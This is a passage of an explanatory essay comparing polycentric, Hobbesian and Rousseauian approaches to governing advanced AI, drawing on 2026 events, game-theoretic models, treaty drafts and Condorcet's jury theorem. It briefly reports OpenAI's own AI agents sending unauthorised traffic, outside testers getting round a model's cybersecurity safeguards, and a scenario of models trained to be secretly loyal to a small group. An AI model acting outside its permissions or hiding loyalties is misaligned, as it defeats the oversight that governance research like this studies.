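# Polycentric governance of advanced AI: dividing authority among developers, regulators and civil society

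## What it means to divide authority over AI

Polycentric governance is an arrangement in which several bodies hold real decision-making power over the same field, partly independent of each other but under some shared rules. The idea comes from the study of American city government. For advanced AI, it concerns who may decide to train a powerful model, release it, restrict its use, or withdraw it once people depend on it. A single supreme authority or a vote could settle all of these matters. At present, the decisions are spread, without any overall plan, among companies, governments, courts, auditors and the public.

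An episode in the summer of 2026 involved most of these bodies at once. On 9 June Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models), launched Claude Fable 5 and a more powerful sibling, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon reported a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls and ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter against the reported method, while Mythos 5 remained available only to a limited number of vetted US organisations.

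### What each actor can do today

Frontier developers have the widest powers, because they decide when to start training. In late November 2026 Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It also set itself a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had forced the delay. But as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*, each developer can slow only its own work.

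At least in the US, the national government can block a release, and so far it has improvised. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* describes the June order as the first known US use of export-control authorities of this kind. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Two weeks after that order, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect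 formalise what the administration already does.

The European Union is the main regional authority. Its AI Act sets common rules for AI in the single market, and the Act's legal force is roughly limited to that market.

Courts can annul an order or award damages, sometimes quickly, but only after somebody brings a case. The Commerce Department ended the Fable 5 freeze by dropping its licence requirement in exchange for security commitments from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

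External auditors are bodies outside the developer that check whether its safety controls exist and work. In December 2026, six companies that had signed an accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may have little power to act on the faults they find. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues judged that at most laboratories an outsider could ask, warn or publish, but could not stop anything.

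Civil society means the organised bodies outside government and the companies, including professional associations, research groups, churches, unions, campaign groups and the press. They can investigate, publish, lobby and sue, but they cannot order a developer to do anything. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, also counts standards bodies and suppliers of computing hardware among the actors that shape advanced AI. Amazon's role in June suggests that a large cloud provider can have more influence than most campaigners.

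Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that different parties hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with no structure connecting them. This slightly overstates the case, because in June a finding by outside testers reached a government that could act, and the government acted three days after launch. Still, no standing procedure obliged anyone to pass the finding on, or the government to respond.

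### The definition

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren set out the concept of polycentricity in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They wrote that "polycentric" "connotes many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Reformers at the time thought a city region's dozens of councils, counties and special districts were too many to govern it well, and wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called the merged version "Gargantua" and asked whether the existing arrangement might have an order of its own.

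Formally independent centres make up a system only to the extent that they take account of each other when they compete, enter into contracts and joint undertakings, and have somewhere to take their conflicts. The wording of the last condition varies between sources. A later reprint of the article has "mediating mechanisms", while the essay *Polycentrism* quotes the 1961 text with "central mechanisms". The difference matters for judging how much state authority the arrangement needs, because a central body probably has authority over the parties, while a mediator need not.

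Whether the centres work together must be checked case by case. The political scientist Michael McGinnis would leave orderly results out of the definition of polycentric governance, since nobody can presume them in advance. This is a useful warning for AI. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Urs Gasser describes AI governance as polycentric because it has many centres of decision, overlapping responsibilities and no single body with ultimate authority. He is describing the arrangement, which does not show that it works.

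Eleven years later Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, conceded that the original article had seriously neglected the general rules within which the centres act. He took the point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who saw a polycentric order as one where many elements act independently and adjust to each other within a common system of rules. Ostrom added that rules do not enforce themselves, so some officials must be able to impose sanctions on others. A polycentric system differs from other systems in that no single office has the ultimate monopoly of legitimate force. This comparison therefore uses the term "coordinating state" for a state that sets common rules, settles disputes between other authorities and steps in against abuse, without taking over their work. Such a state has to be strong enough to discipline a frontier developer but restrained enough not to run it, which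 is difficult to achieve.

Ostrom also listed three conditions for a polycentric system to perform efficiently. The units of government must match the scale of the effects they deal with. They must have ways to cooperate where joint action benefits all of them. And there must be another way to resolve conflicts they cannot settle among themselves.

### Four neighbouring ideas

People most often confuse polycentric governance with decentralisation. When a centre decentralises, it hands out some authority and can presumably take it back. In a polycentric arrangement, no centre can take back the authority that others hold. A ministry that lets developers test their own models, but can cancel that permission at any time, has delegated the testing and kept the authority.

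Federalism is close to polycentric governance. Ostrom thought that the design of Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, with its federal structure and separation of powers under a limited constitution, met the definition. But federalism divides authority among governments, while a polycentric arrangement can also give decision power to a professional body, a standards organisation or a firm. A federal system can also stop being polycentric in practice, even if its constitution still divides authority, when one group of decision makers comes to dominate every office.

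Consultation lets people comment on a decision without giving them authority over it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited six weeks of public comment. The comments may well improve the code, but Microsoft still decides what goes into it, so there is only one centre of authority, however many people it consults.

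Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher body should act only where a lower one cannot do the task adequately. It can justify moving authority up as easily as down. Ostrom and colleagues proposed a related test, the criterion of control, which requires an authority's boundaries to include the events it is supposed to control. Pasadena, for example, could do little about its severe smog because the polluted air covered a far larger area than the city. The job passed to county districts and then increasingly to the state of California. By the same reasoning, subsidiarity could justify a world regulator for an AI model with users in most countries.

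### The two rivals

Under centralised control, one authority has the final say on every question in a field and can overrule all others. Hobbes made the classic argument for such a system, which Ostrom called monocentric. Ostrom and his colleagues accepted that "Gargantua", their name for a single metropolitan government, was the right size to run harbours, airports and mass transit. But they argued that its hierarchy made it slow to respond, so that residents might wait two or three years for a pavement they were paying for themselves. They did not assume in advance that either system was better. A single authority has trouble recognising small publics, while a polycentric system has trouble serving large ones, and they doubted that either problem was easier to solve than the other.

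Majoritarian decision settles a question by the larger number of votes among those entitled to decide. Rousseau is the key thinker on this, though he wanted a vote to do more than count private wishes. The difficulty is deciding who is entitled. Ostrom and colleagues distinguished the public, meaning everyone a decision affects, from the political community, meaning everyone the decision makers take into account. Ideally the two are the same. When a city discharges its sewage below its own boundary, the people downstream may have no voice. The opposite mistake is to include people the decision hardly affects, as when three million citizens take part in planning a neighbourhood playground. An American majority could vote to keep a model running or to shut it off, and either way much of the affected public would live abroad.

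No real system is purely monocentric or polycentric. Ostrom allowed that a mainly monocentric system can contain polycentric elements, and the reverse. The United States in December 2026 was mixed in this way. Anthropic put off a training run on its own authority. The executive had shown in June that it could force a model off the market. Congress was considering bills that would centralise the power to block a release but leave stronger state laws in place. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether AI governance as a whole is polycentric, because the answer can differ between the decision to train a model and the decision to withdraw it.

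### Why AI is a hard case

In their theory of metropolitan government, Ostrom and colleagues expected useful competition where many local governments sat close together and anyone could compare their performance. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the White House meeting in December involved just six companies. A small group should find it easier to agree, but each member has a lot to lose by going first. The 1961 article describes the same problem with smoke. A town that enforces pollution rules puts its own firms at a disadvantage, so every town uses its neighbors' inaction to excuse its own. Similarly, a developer that pauses alone bears all the losses, while everybody shares the benefit. Amodei's answer is legislation, including a regulator able to ban a release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

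AI models can also harm people who are neither their developers nor their customers. A customer can stop paying for a bad model, but if someone uses the model to attack a hospital or software firm, the victim may have no dealings with the developer and may be in any country.

Speed is another problem. Water districts could litigate for years over an underground basin because the basin would still be there when they finished. AI changes faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's own AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, even though they had full access from inside the company. An outside body that waits for a report, a hearing and an appeal could easily end up ruling on a model that the developer has already replaced.

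Lack of knowledge may be the worst of these problems, since the companies hold most of the evidence and disagree about what it means. Anthropic maintained that the Fable 5 workaround exposed only a narrow set of routine defensive tasks, which several rival models could also do. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* carried a different account, in which Amazon and five other companies testing the release had opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Neither ordinary citizens nor judges had an independent way to tell which account was right. Outside testing did find the flaw, which supports having several centres of authority, but the testers were companies with access to the model.

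### Five questions for every case

A constitution or company policy can name a dozen authorities without making clear whether any of them has real power. These five questions apply to every case that follows, starting with the Fable 5 episode.

1. Who may decide? This means the body whose yes is enough for the thing to happen. Anthropic took the decision to launch.

2. Who may overrule? A right to object does not count; the overruling body must be able to make the decision come out differently. The US government could do so, and it did.

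3. Who can see what is happening? Anthropic could, along with the companies that tested the model. The government learned of the problem from Amazon's report.

4. Who can stop it in time? The power has to work before the damage is beyond repair. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on servers that it could cut off, so an order addressed to one company was enough. Had Anthropic published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), no order could have called the copies back.

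5. To whom do they answer? Someone must be able to demand reasons and attach consequences to bad ones. The Commerce Department answers to the president, to Congress and to American courts. Anthropic answers to its investors and customers, and to the governments whose laws bind it. The foreign users whom the order named could complain to Anthropic, but they had no vote over the department that had shut them out.

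## Hobbes and the proposals for a single authority over AI

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that King, Lords and Commons each held a share of the supreme power. He argued that, to keep civil peace, a state needs one authority that nobody can overrule. Several current proposals for AI apply similar reasoning to rival developers or rival states instead of quarrelling individuals.

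### From distrust to an undivided sovereign

Hobbes begins his argument in chapter 13 by claiming that people are roughly equal in ability. They differ in strength and wit, but even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. This equality gives them equal hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Neither can trust the other to hold back, so the safest course for each is to strike first and keep subduing people until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat.

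Hobbes calls the distrust "diffidence" and the response to it "anticipation". He thinks many people would be content with a modest share, but as long as a few enjoy conquest for its own sake, the rest cannot survive by defence alone and have to expand too. The result is a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because everyone knows that the others are ready to fight. Few people farm, build or trade in such conditions, since nobody can count on keeping the results.

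Hobbes argues in chapter 17 that an agreement to stop fighting is not enough, because people keep their promises only when they can do so safely. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", he writes. A small alliance gives little security, since a few extra fighters on either side are enough to decide the outcome. An alliance against a common enemy falls apart once the enemy is gone or the members disagree about who the enemy is. He proposes that everyone agree with everyone else to hand all their power to one man or one assembly, and to treat that ruler's acts as their own.

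In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists the powers the sovereign must hold, including control of the army, taxation, the courts, lawmaking, the choice of ministers and the power to decide which doctrines people may publish. The sovereign can let others coin money, but he must keep the main powers together because they depend on each other. The courts are useless if he gives up the army that enforces their judgments, and he cannot pay the army without taxation. The sovereign is also not a party to the agreement that created him. His subjects made it with each other, so he cannot break it, and they cannot depose him by claiming that he has.

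John Locke made the classic objection in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He thought it absurd that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by putting themselves in the power of a lion. He considered one ruler commanding a hundred thousand men more dangerous than a hundred thousand separate individuals. Hobbes had already answered such complaints by arguing that even the worst government hurts people less than civil war does, and that a ruler has little to gain from ruining his subjects, because his own strength comes from theirs. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he adds that a judge set over the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a judge in turn, and so on without end.

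The endless chain of judges is a problem for anyone who wants a final overseer. It is less of a problem if several bodies check each other and none is final. Hobbes mostly responds to that arrangement by repeating that divided powers destroy each other. AI poses a greater challenge to his claim that a ruler needs thriving subjects, because a government whose soldiers and workers were mostly machines would need its people much less.

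In chapter 22 of Leviathan, Hobbes treats corporations, towns, universities and churches as subordinate bodies. Whoever represents one has only the power that the sovereign's letters and the ordinary law allow. A member with a grievance takes it to the sovereign's judges. A trading company can sue a member who owes it money, but it cannot imprison him. Hobbes is more hostile in chapter 29, where he compares a great number of corporations to worms in the entrails of the state. On this view, a frontier developer should hold something like a government charter that sets out what the developer may train and release. The licence in the proposed MONITOR Act would come close to that.

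### A race between two developers

Two AI developers that distrust each other are in much the same position as Hobbes's individuals. Suppose Alpha and Beta each choose once between developing carefully and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The figures here are invented. Coming first is worth 100 to a developer and coming second is worth nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first, which is worth 50 on average. If only one races, it comes first. Each developer that races also adds to the chance of a disaster that would hurt both, which reduces both developers' payoffs by 20 on average.

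| Alpha's result, then Beta's | Beta is careful | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha is careful** | 50, 50 | −20, 80 |
| **Alpha races** | 80, −20 | 10, 10 |

Whatever Beta does, Alpha gets more by racing: 80 instead of 50 if Beta is careful, and 10 instead of −20 if Beta races. The same is true for Beta, so both race and get 10 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

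The result depends on how bad each developer thinks a disaster would be. Let *c* be the expected loss that each racer adds. Against a careful rival, racing yields 100 − *c* and being careful yields 50. Against a racer, racing yields 50 − 2*c* and being careful yields −*c*. In both cases, racing is better only if *c* is below 50, and a developer that put it higher would be careful even if its rival raced. But the table includes only the developers' own losses, not the public's, so a race could make sense for both companies and still be terrible for everyone else.

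The example also assumes that second place is worthless, that the developers choose only once, and that neither can see or punish what the other does. If second place pays well, or the developers can retaliate later, being careful may become the better choice.

A small change brings the example closer to what Hobbes meant by diffidence. Suppose that *c* is 60 and that a second racer adds no danger beyond what the first creates. Alpha now does better by being careful if its rival is careful (50 instead of 40), but it still does better by racing if its rival races (−10 instead of −60). Neither developer wants a race, but each will start one if it expects the other to. In this version, known as an assurance game, reliable information about the other side might be enough to prevent a race.

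In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to punish racing, because information alone is not enough. The penalty must exceed 30, which is what a racer gains by racing whatever its rival does. If the authority catches only half of those who race, the penalty must exceed 60, so a common power needs good inspectors as well as force.

### One Western project

Merging companies is the most direct way to end a race among them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, discusses replacing the West's competing efforts with a single one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The project would control the training of the most advanced models, the pooled computing power and the terms on which others could use the results. To enforce the project's monopoly, the state would presumably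 have to take over the companies or forbid them to train rival models.

Merging Western AI companies into a single project would mostly stop the racing among them, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation might have slowed the companies even without a merger. Merging would also remove some benefits of competition, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

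A merger would end the rivalry among American developers, as Hobbes's sovereign ends conflict among subjects, but it might worsen the rivalry between states. Pooled chips might lengthen the American lead over China and leave time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American model, or even blockading Taiwan. A government that had promoted the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop at the crucial moment. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more help from the state, but it would attract more serious attacks.

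Forethought worries most about the power a single AI project would have. With several projects, competitors have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and each has to sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would also work so closely with the US government that two centres of power would nearly become one. A small group could then use AI to seize permanent control of the state. It might, for example, train the models to be secretly loyal to it, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice.

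A charter could limit what the project may do, and private companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. Forethought considers these safeguards weaker than real rivals, because whoever runs the project could drop them, while a company that ignores its competitors loses business. James Madison made a similar argument about constitutions in *Federalist* 51 (1788). He wrote that a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself, and that written limits will not make it control itself unless the people in each branch have the means and the personal motive to resist the others.

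Hobbes rejected divided authority. He argued that if one body raises the money, another commands the army and several must agree on the laws, the result is three factions rather than one state. He compared it to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side. The United States has had a divided government since 1789 and only one civil war, so Hobbes probably overstated the danger. But a Hobbesian could reply that, unlike a civil war, a disaster with advanced AI may be impossible to recover from. They could add that rival developers can check each other only by keeping up with each other, which continues the race to develop AI, and that having more developers makes it more likely that one of them is reckless.

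Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, though Forethought considers the question very uncertain. It had seen no plan for internal checks that looked nearly strong enough. Concentrated power is a concern even without a coup. Anthropic could dispute the demands of the US Department of War, but a merged project under government control could hardly do so.

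### Rulers who can outthink their subjects

Hobbes assumed that people have roughly equal ability. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government in general make a similar assumption, that rulers and ruled have minds of the same kind and comparable power. To test this assumption, Rost imagines that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or institution, holds a limited office. The AI has a defined mandate, and humans can override it and must periodically renew its authority.

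Rost asks whether such a ruler could be legitimate, accountable, open to correction, unable to dominate people, confined to its task, and safe if it failed. Any design that fits the description would fall short on four of these tests because of the gap in ability. Better institutions might fix two of the failures. The ruler's mandate would tend to grow, since the AI really would do most jobs better, but courts could police the mandate. Having several AI systems check each other could address the danger that a single ruler is a single point of failure. Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet to the problems of legitimacy and domination. Citizens cannot accept or reject reasons they are unable to follow, and they cannot effectively contest the decisions of a ruler that outthinks them at every step.

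Rost also describes how checks on a ruler can fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators with economists on their staff can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint somebody else. But if overseers cannot judge the ruler's work at all, they lose all of these checks.

Rost's ruler is an AI, whereas the head of a single Western project would be a human with exclusive use of one. The same problem seems likely to arise in both cases, because legislators with ordinary tools would be trying to check officials who had far better ones.

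A Hobbesian would deny that subjects need to follow their ruler's reasons, because they authorise the sovereign in advance and owe obedience for as long as it can protect them. Hobbes would have rejected several of Rost's tests, which come from democratic and republican thought. Rost answers the charge of circularity by arguing that the tests give mixed results for existing bodies, which they would not do if the outcome were fixed beforehand. But Hobbes's own test has the same difficulty too. Subjects must be able to tell whether the sovereign is protecting them, and a much cleverer ruler could shape the evidence by which they judge.

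### A consortium of governments

A consortium would put the project under several states. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores joint AGI development by governments, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought presents the work as unfinished.

In a joint international project, a central body would control the training of frontier models, and member states would share the decisions and the results. To be the only project of its kind, it would need its members to ban private rivals at home. It would have no police or courts of its own, so it would presumably rely on theirs. Foreign partners would have a strong interest in stopping an American official who tried to seize power through the project. Members could also obstruct each other, and they would first have to agree on a founding treaty.

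Earlier international bodies offer some evidence of how a single authority over AI might work. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares fields that have one central institution with fields that have many scattered ones. Its main example of a powerful central institution is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

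Environmental policy has no such centre, and its treaties have worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as a substitute for the chemicals that damage it. HFCs are potent greenhouse gases. Governments resolved the conflict only with the Kigali Amendment, almost three decades later.

Cihon and colleagues also caution that major economic institutions such as the WTO had American support, so their authority may have come from American power. If so, a WTO for AI would work only while the leading AI states wanted it to, as Hobbes would have expected of an institution with no army.

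Centralising authority also takes time. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%, though those talks covered much more than tariffs. Both figures measure how long states took to reach agreement, so they are weak evidence of how fast a central body acts once it exists. Even so, an AI treaty that took 91 months to negotiate would be agreed more than seven years after the models that prompted it appeared.

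A central body usually has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. A central body can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests it oversees. Lobbyists find it cheaper to influence one body than many, although a fragmented system favours those who can afford to send people to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues reach no general verdict. They think a well-designed central body could improve on fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse than none because it would block better attempts.

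### A treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants a common power that would forbid the most dangerous work rather than do it itself. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

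The coalition would control large-scale computing. The draft measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

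To enforce the limits, police and intelligence services would look for existing AI chips by tracing supply chains, watching power consumption and listening to whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips at those sites.

The treaty would also ban some research, a step Scher and colleagues regret but consider necessary. They use an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without permission. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor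 through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

If a state stayed out or cheated, the coalition would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. It could then disrupt the offending project by other means, which the drafters do not specify.

An Executive Council would make the decisions, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly and avoid delays like those of the Uruguay Round of trade talks. Other countries would have to follow the rules of a council that did not answer to them and that they could not overrule. Inspectors and intelligence services could see most large training runs, and the coalition could probably stop a third country in time because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. But if Washington and Beijing fell out, no higher authority could enforce the treaty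 between them, and they would be bound only by what Hobbes called a covenant without the sword.

Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals who face an urgent common threat. Hobbes expected such coalitions to break up once the members no longer agreed on the enemy. This arrangement could break up the same way if one government came to believe that it could control a superintelligence, or that the other was secretly building one. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building the technology themselves.

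Locke's objection applies to the treaty too, since a body that tracks chips, training runs and researchers could abuse its powers. Scher and colleagues answer much as Hobbes did, that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people to control it. The treaty would keep superintelligence from everyone, including the council, and so would avoid the gap between rulers and ruled that worries Rost. This is a better answer than advocates of a single Western project can give. But it is much less persuasive to people who expect superintelligence only in several decades, because they would be accepting the surveillance long before the danger.

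### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When the draft treaty appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. The United States and China then agreed on something much smaller. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

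A dialogue gives neither government the power to inspect or punish the other. Hobbes thought states normally stood in this relation. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on each other, but he did not think they needed a sovereign above them as individuals do. Kings in this posture still protect their subjects' work, he wrote, so the misery of the state of nature does not follow. This argument is weaker for AI, because a race between two states could end in disaster for the people of both.

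How much the talks can achieve depends on what each government wants. If each would rather win than have both hold back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and talking will change little. If each would hold back provided it could trust the other, prompt warnings about accidents could reduce the fear that drives the race. Each side would still need a way to see what the other was training, which the treaty's drafters think probably requires inspectors with physical access to the chips.

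## Rousseau and the attempts to let the public decide about AI

In *The Social Contract* (1762), the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau agreed with Hobbes that supreme power is indivisible. But unlike Hobbes, whose subjects hand that power permanently to a ruler, Rousseau thought the people as a whole must always keep it. His theory is the best-known defence of letting the public decide, but most modern votes or surveys about AI could not meet his conditions for a good vote.

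### The general will

Rousseau argues in Book II of *The Social Contract* that a people cannot transfer its sovereignty. A person can agree with a ruler's decision today but cannot sensibly promise to want whatever the ruler wants tomorrow. A people that promised simply to obey would have a master and would no longer be a people. On this view, citizens could not bind themselves permanently to a treaty council or a single AI project whose decisions they could not reverse.

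Rousseau also denies that sovereignty can be divided. He argues that a will belongs either to the whole people or to only some of them, and that the will of only some is at most an order from officials. He compares writers who split sovereignty into lawmaking, taxation, justice and war to the Japanese jugglers who were said to cut up a child, throw the pieces into the air and catch the child whole. He thinks these powers are only ways of carrying out the people's will.

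Rousseau distinguishes the general will, which is what citizens want when each asks what serves the common interest, from the will of all, which is the sum of their private wishes. Suppose a country votes on whether hospitals may use AI to diagnose patients without a doctor. A radiologist votes no to protect her job, and a shareholder in the AI company votes yes to raise the value of his shares. If everyone votes like this, the result is the will of all. To find the general will, the radiologist and the shareholder would both have to ask which rule is best for anyone who might fall ill.

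Rousseau thinks laws must apply to everyone because they come from everyone. The people may set a general rule, but they should not judge a particular person or case. When the Athenians voted honours to one man and penalties to another, he says, they were acting as officials and no longer as the sovereign. A modern electorate could therefore vote that no developer may release a model that fails a certain safety test, but the government should decide whether Claude Fable 5 failed it. In Book III, Rousseau describes the government as the people's agent, with officials who hold their power on commission. The people can limit, change or take back that power whenever they like.

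Rousseau argues in Book IV that only the original agreement to form a state needs everyone's consent. After that, the majority binds the rest. A citizen voting on a law gives an opinion about whether it fits the general will, so anyone on the losing side was mistaken. Rousseau adds that this works only as long as the majority still cares about the common good, and that otherwise nobody is free, whichever side they take.

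Rousseau gives two rules for how large a majority should be. The vote should come closer to unanimity as the matter gets graver. The margin can be smaller when the matter is more urgent, and a majority of one is enough when people need an answer at once. These rules conflict when a decision is both grave and urgent, such as whether to shut down a model that is helping criminals attack hospitals. Rousseau says only that a good system combines them. A system could do this by letting a narrow majority suspend a type of model for a few weeks and requiring a much larger one to ban it permanently.

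### Why Rousseau distrusted intermediate bodies

Polycentric governance relies on bodies between the citizen and the state, such as companies, professional associations and churches. Rousseau calls them partial associations and considers them a danger to the general will. Each develops a will that its members share, but from the state's point of view that will is only a private interest. Its members then vote as a bloc, so there are in effect only as many votes as there are associations. If one association outgrows all the others, its private opinion wins.

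Rousseau expects officials to think first as private people, then as members of the governing body and only then as citizens, which is the reverse of the order society needs. Staff at a frontier developer probably think in the same order. An engineer may care about the public and still find it hard to see why her own company should be the one to stop.

Rousseau would prefer a state with no partial associations. If they exist, he wants as many as possible, all roughly equal. One of his examples is Servius, an early king of Rome, who replaced the city's three tribes with four based on neighbourhoods because the tribe made up of foreigners was outgrowing the other two.

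This exception helps polycentric governance less than it may seem to. Frontier developers are few and very large, so Rousseau would advise breaking them up or building up their rivals. He also never suggests giving associations any authority. Having many of them only stops any one from dominating the vote. He could accept a dozen separate agencies to test models and inspect companies, provided the people could dismiss every one of them, but that would be decentralisation rather than polycentric governance.

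### When a majority is likely to be right

Rousseau gives little reason to think that counting votes will reveal the right answer. The French mathematician Condorcet supplied one in 1785 with what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If *p* is below one half, that chance falls towards zero.

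Take three voters with *p* = 0.55. The chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 0.17. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.41. Together these give the majority a 57% chance of being right, slightly better than one voter alone. For 101 voters, the same method adds up the chances of every result from 51 correct votes to 101:

P = Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*) ≈ 0.84

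Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. On average about 55.6 of the 101 voters will be right, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is wrong only if the number who are right falls about one standard deviation or more below the average.

| Number of voters | Majority right if *p* = 0.55 | Majority right if *p* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
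| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If a proposal needs two-thirds of the vote, the 101 voters with *p* = 0.55 will pass a correct proposal less than 1% of the time and will almost never pass a wrong one. Rousseau's rule that grave matters need larger majorities therefore favours whatever happens when a vote fails, which protects developers if development continues by default.

Shared information weakens the theorem most. Suppose a third of the 101 voters get their opinions from each of three news outlets, and each outlet is right 55% of the time. The majority is then right only 57% of the time, as if there were three voters. Rousseau objected to associations for much the same reason. In the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards, the public had little information beyond Anthropic's account and the government's, so millions of voters would have added hardly any independent judgement.

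Technical difficulty is a problem if it pushes *p* below one half. Ignorance alone would not do this, since someone who tosses a coin is right half the time. Voters do worse than a coin only when something misleads most of them in the same direction. For example, a chatbot may seem safe because it answers politely, even though politeness is no evidence of whether it can help someone write malware. In such a case, adding voters makes a wrong decision more likely. People can better judge a proposed data centre near their homes, because they know what they pay for electricity and can hear the noise from existing sites.

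The theorem also assumes that somebody has already chosen the two options. With three options, the order of voting can decide the result, a problem Condorcet also discovered. Suppose a third of voters prefer a ban on frontier training, then a licence, then no rules. Another third prefer a licence, then no rules, then a ban. The rest prefer no rules, then a ban, then a licence. Two-thirds would choose a ban over a licence, two-thirds a licence over no rules, and two-thirds no rules over a ban. A chairman who wants no rules can get that result by putting the ban against the licence first, then the winner against no rules.

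Many questions about AI have no correct answer in Rousseau's sense. Whether a chatbot should joke about religion depends on what people value, and a vote can show only how many people favor each answer.

### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to help write the rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of principles that the models use to judge their own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the researchers drew up a second constitution from public suggestions.

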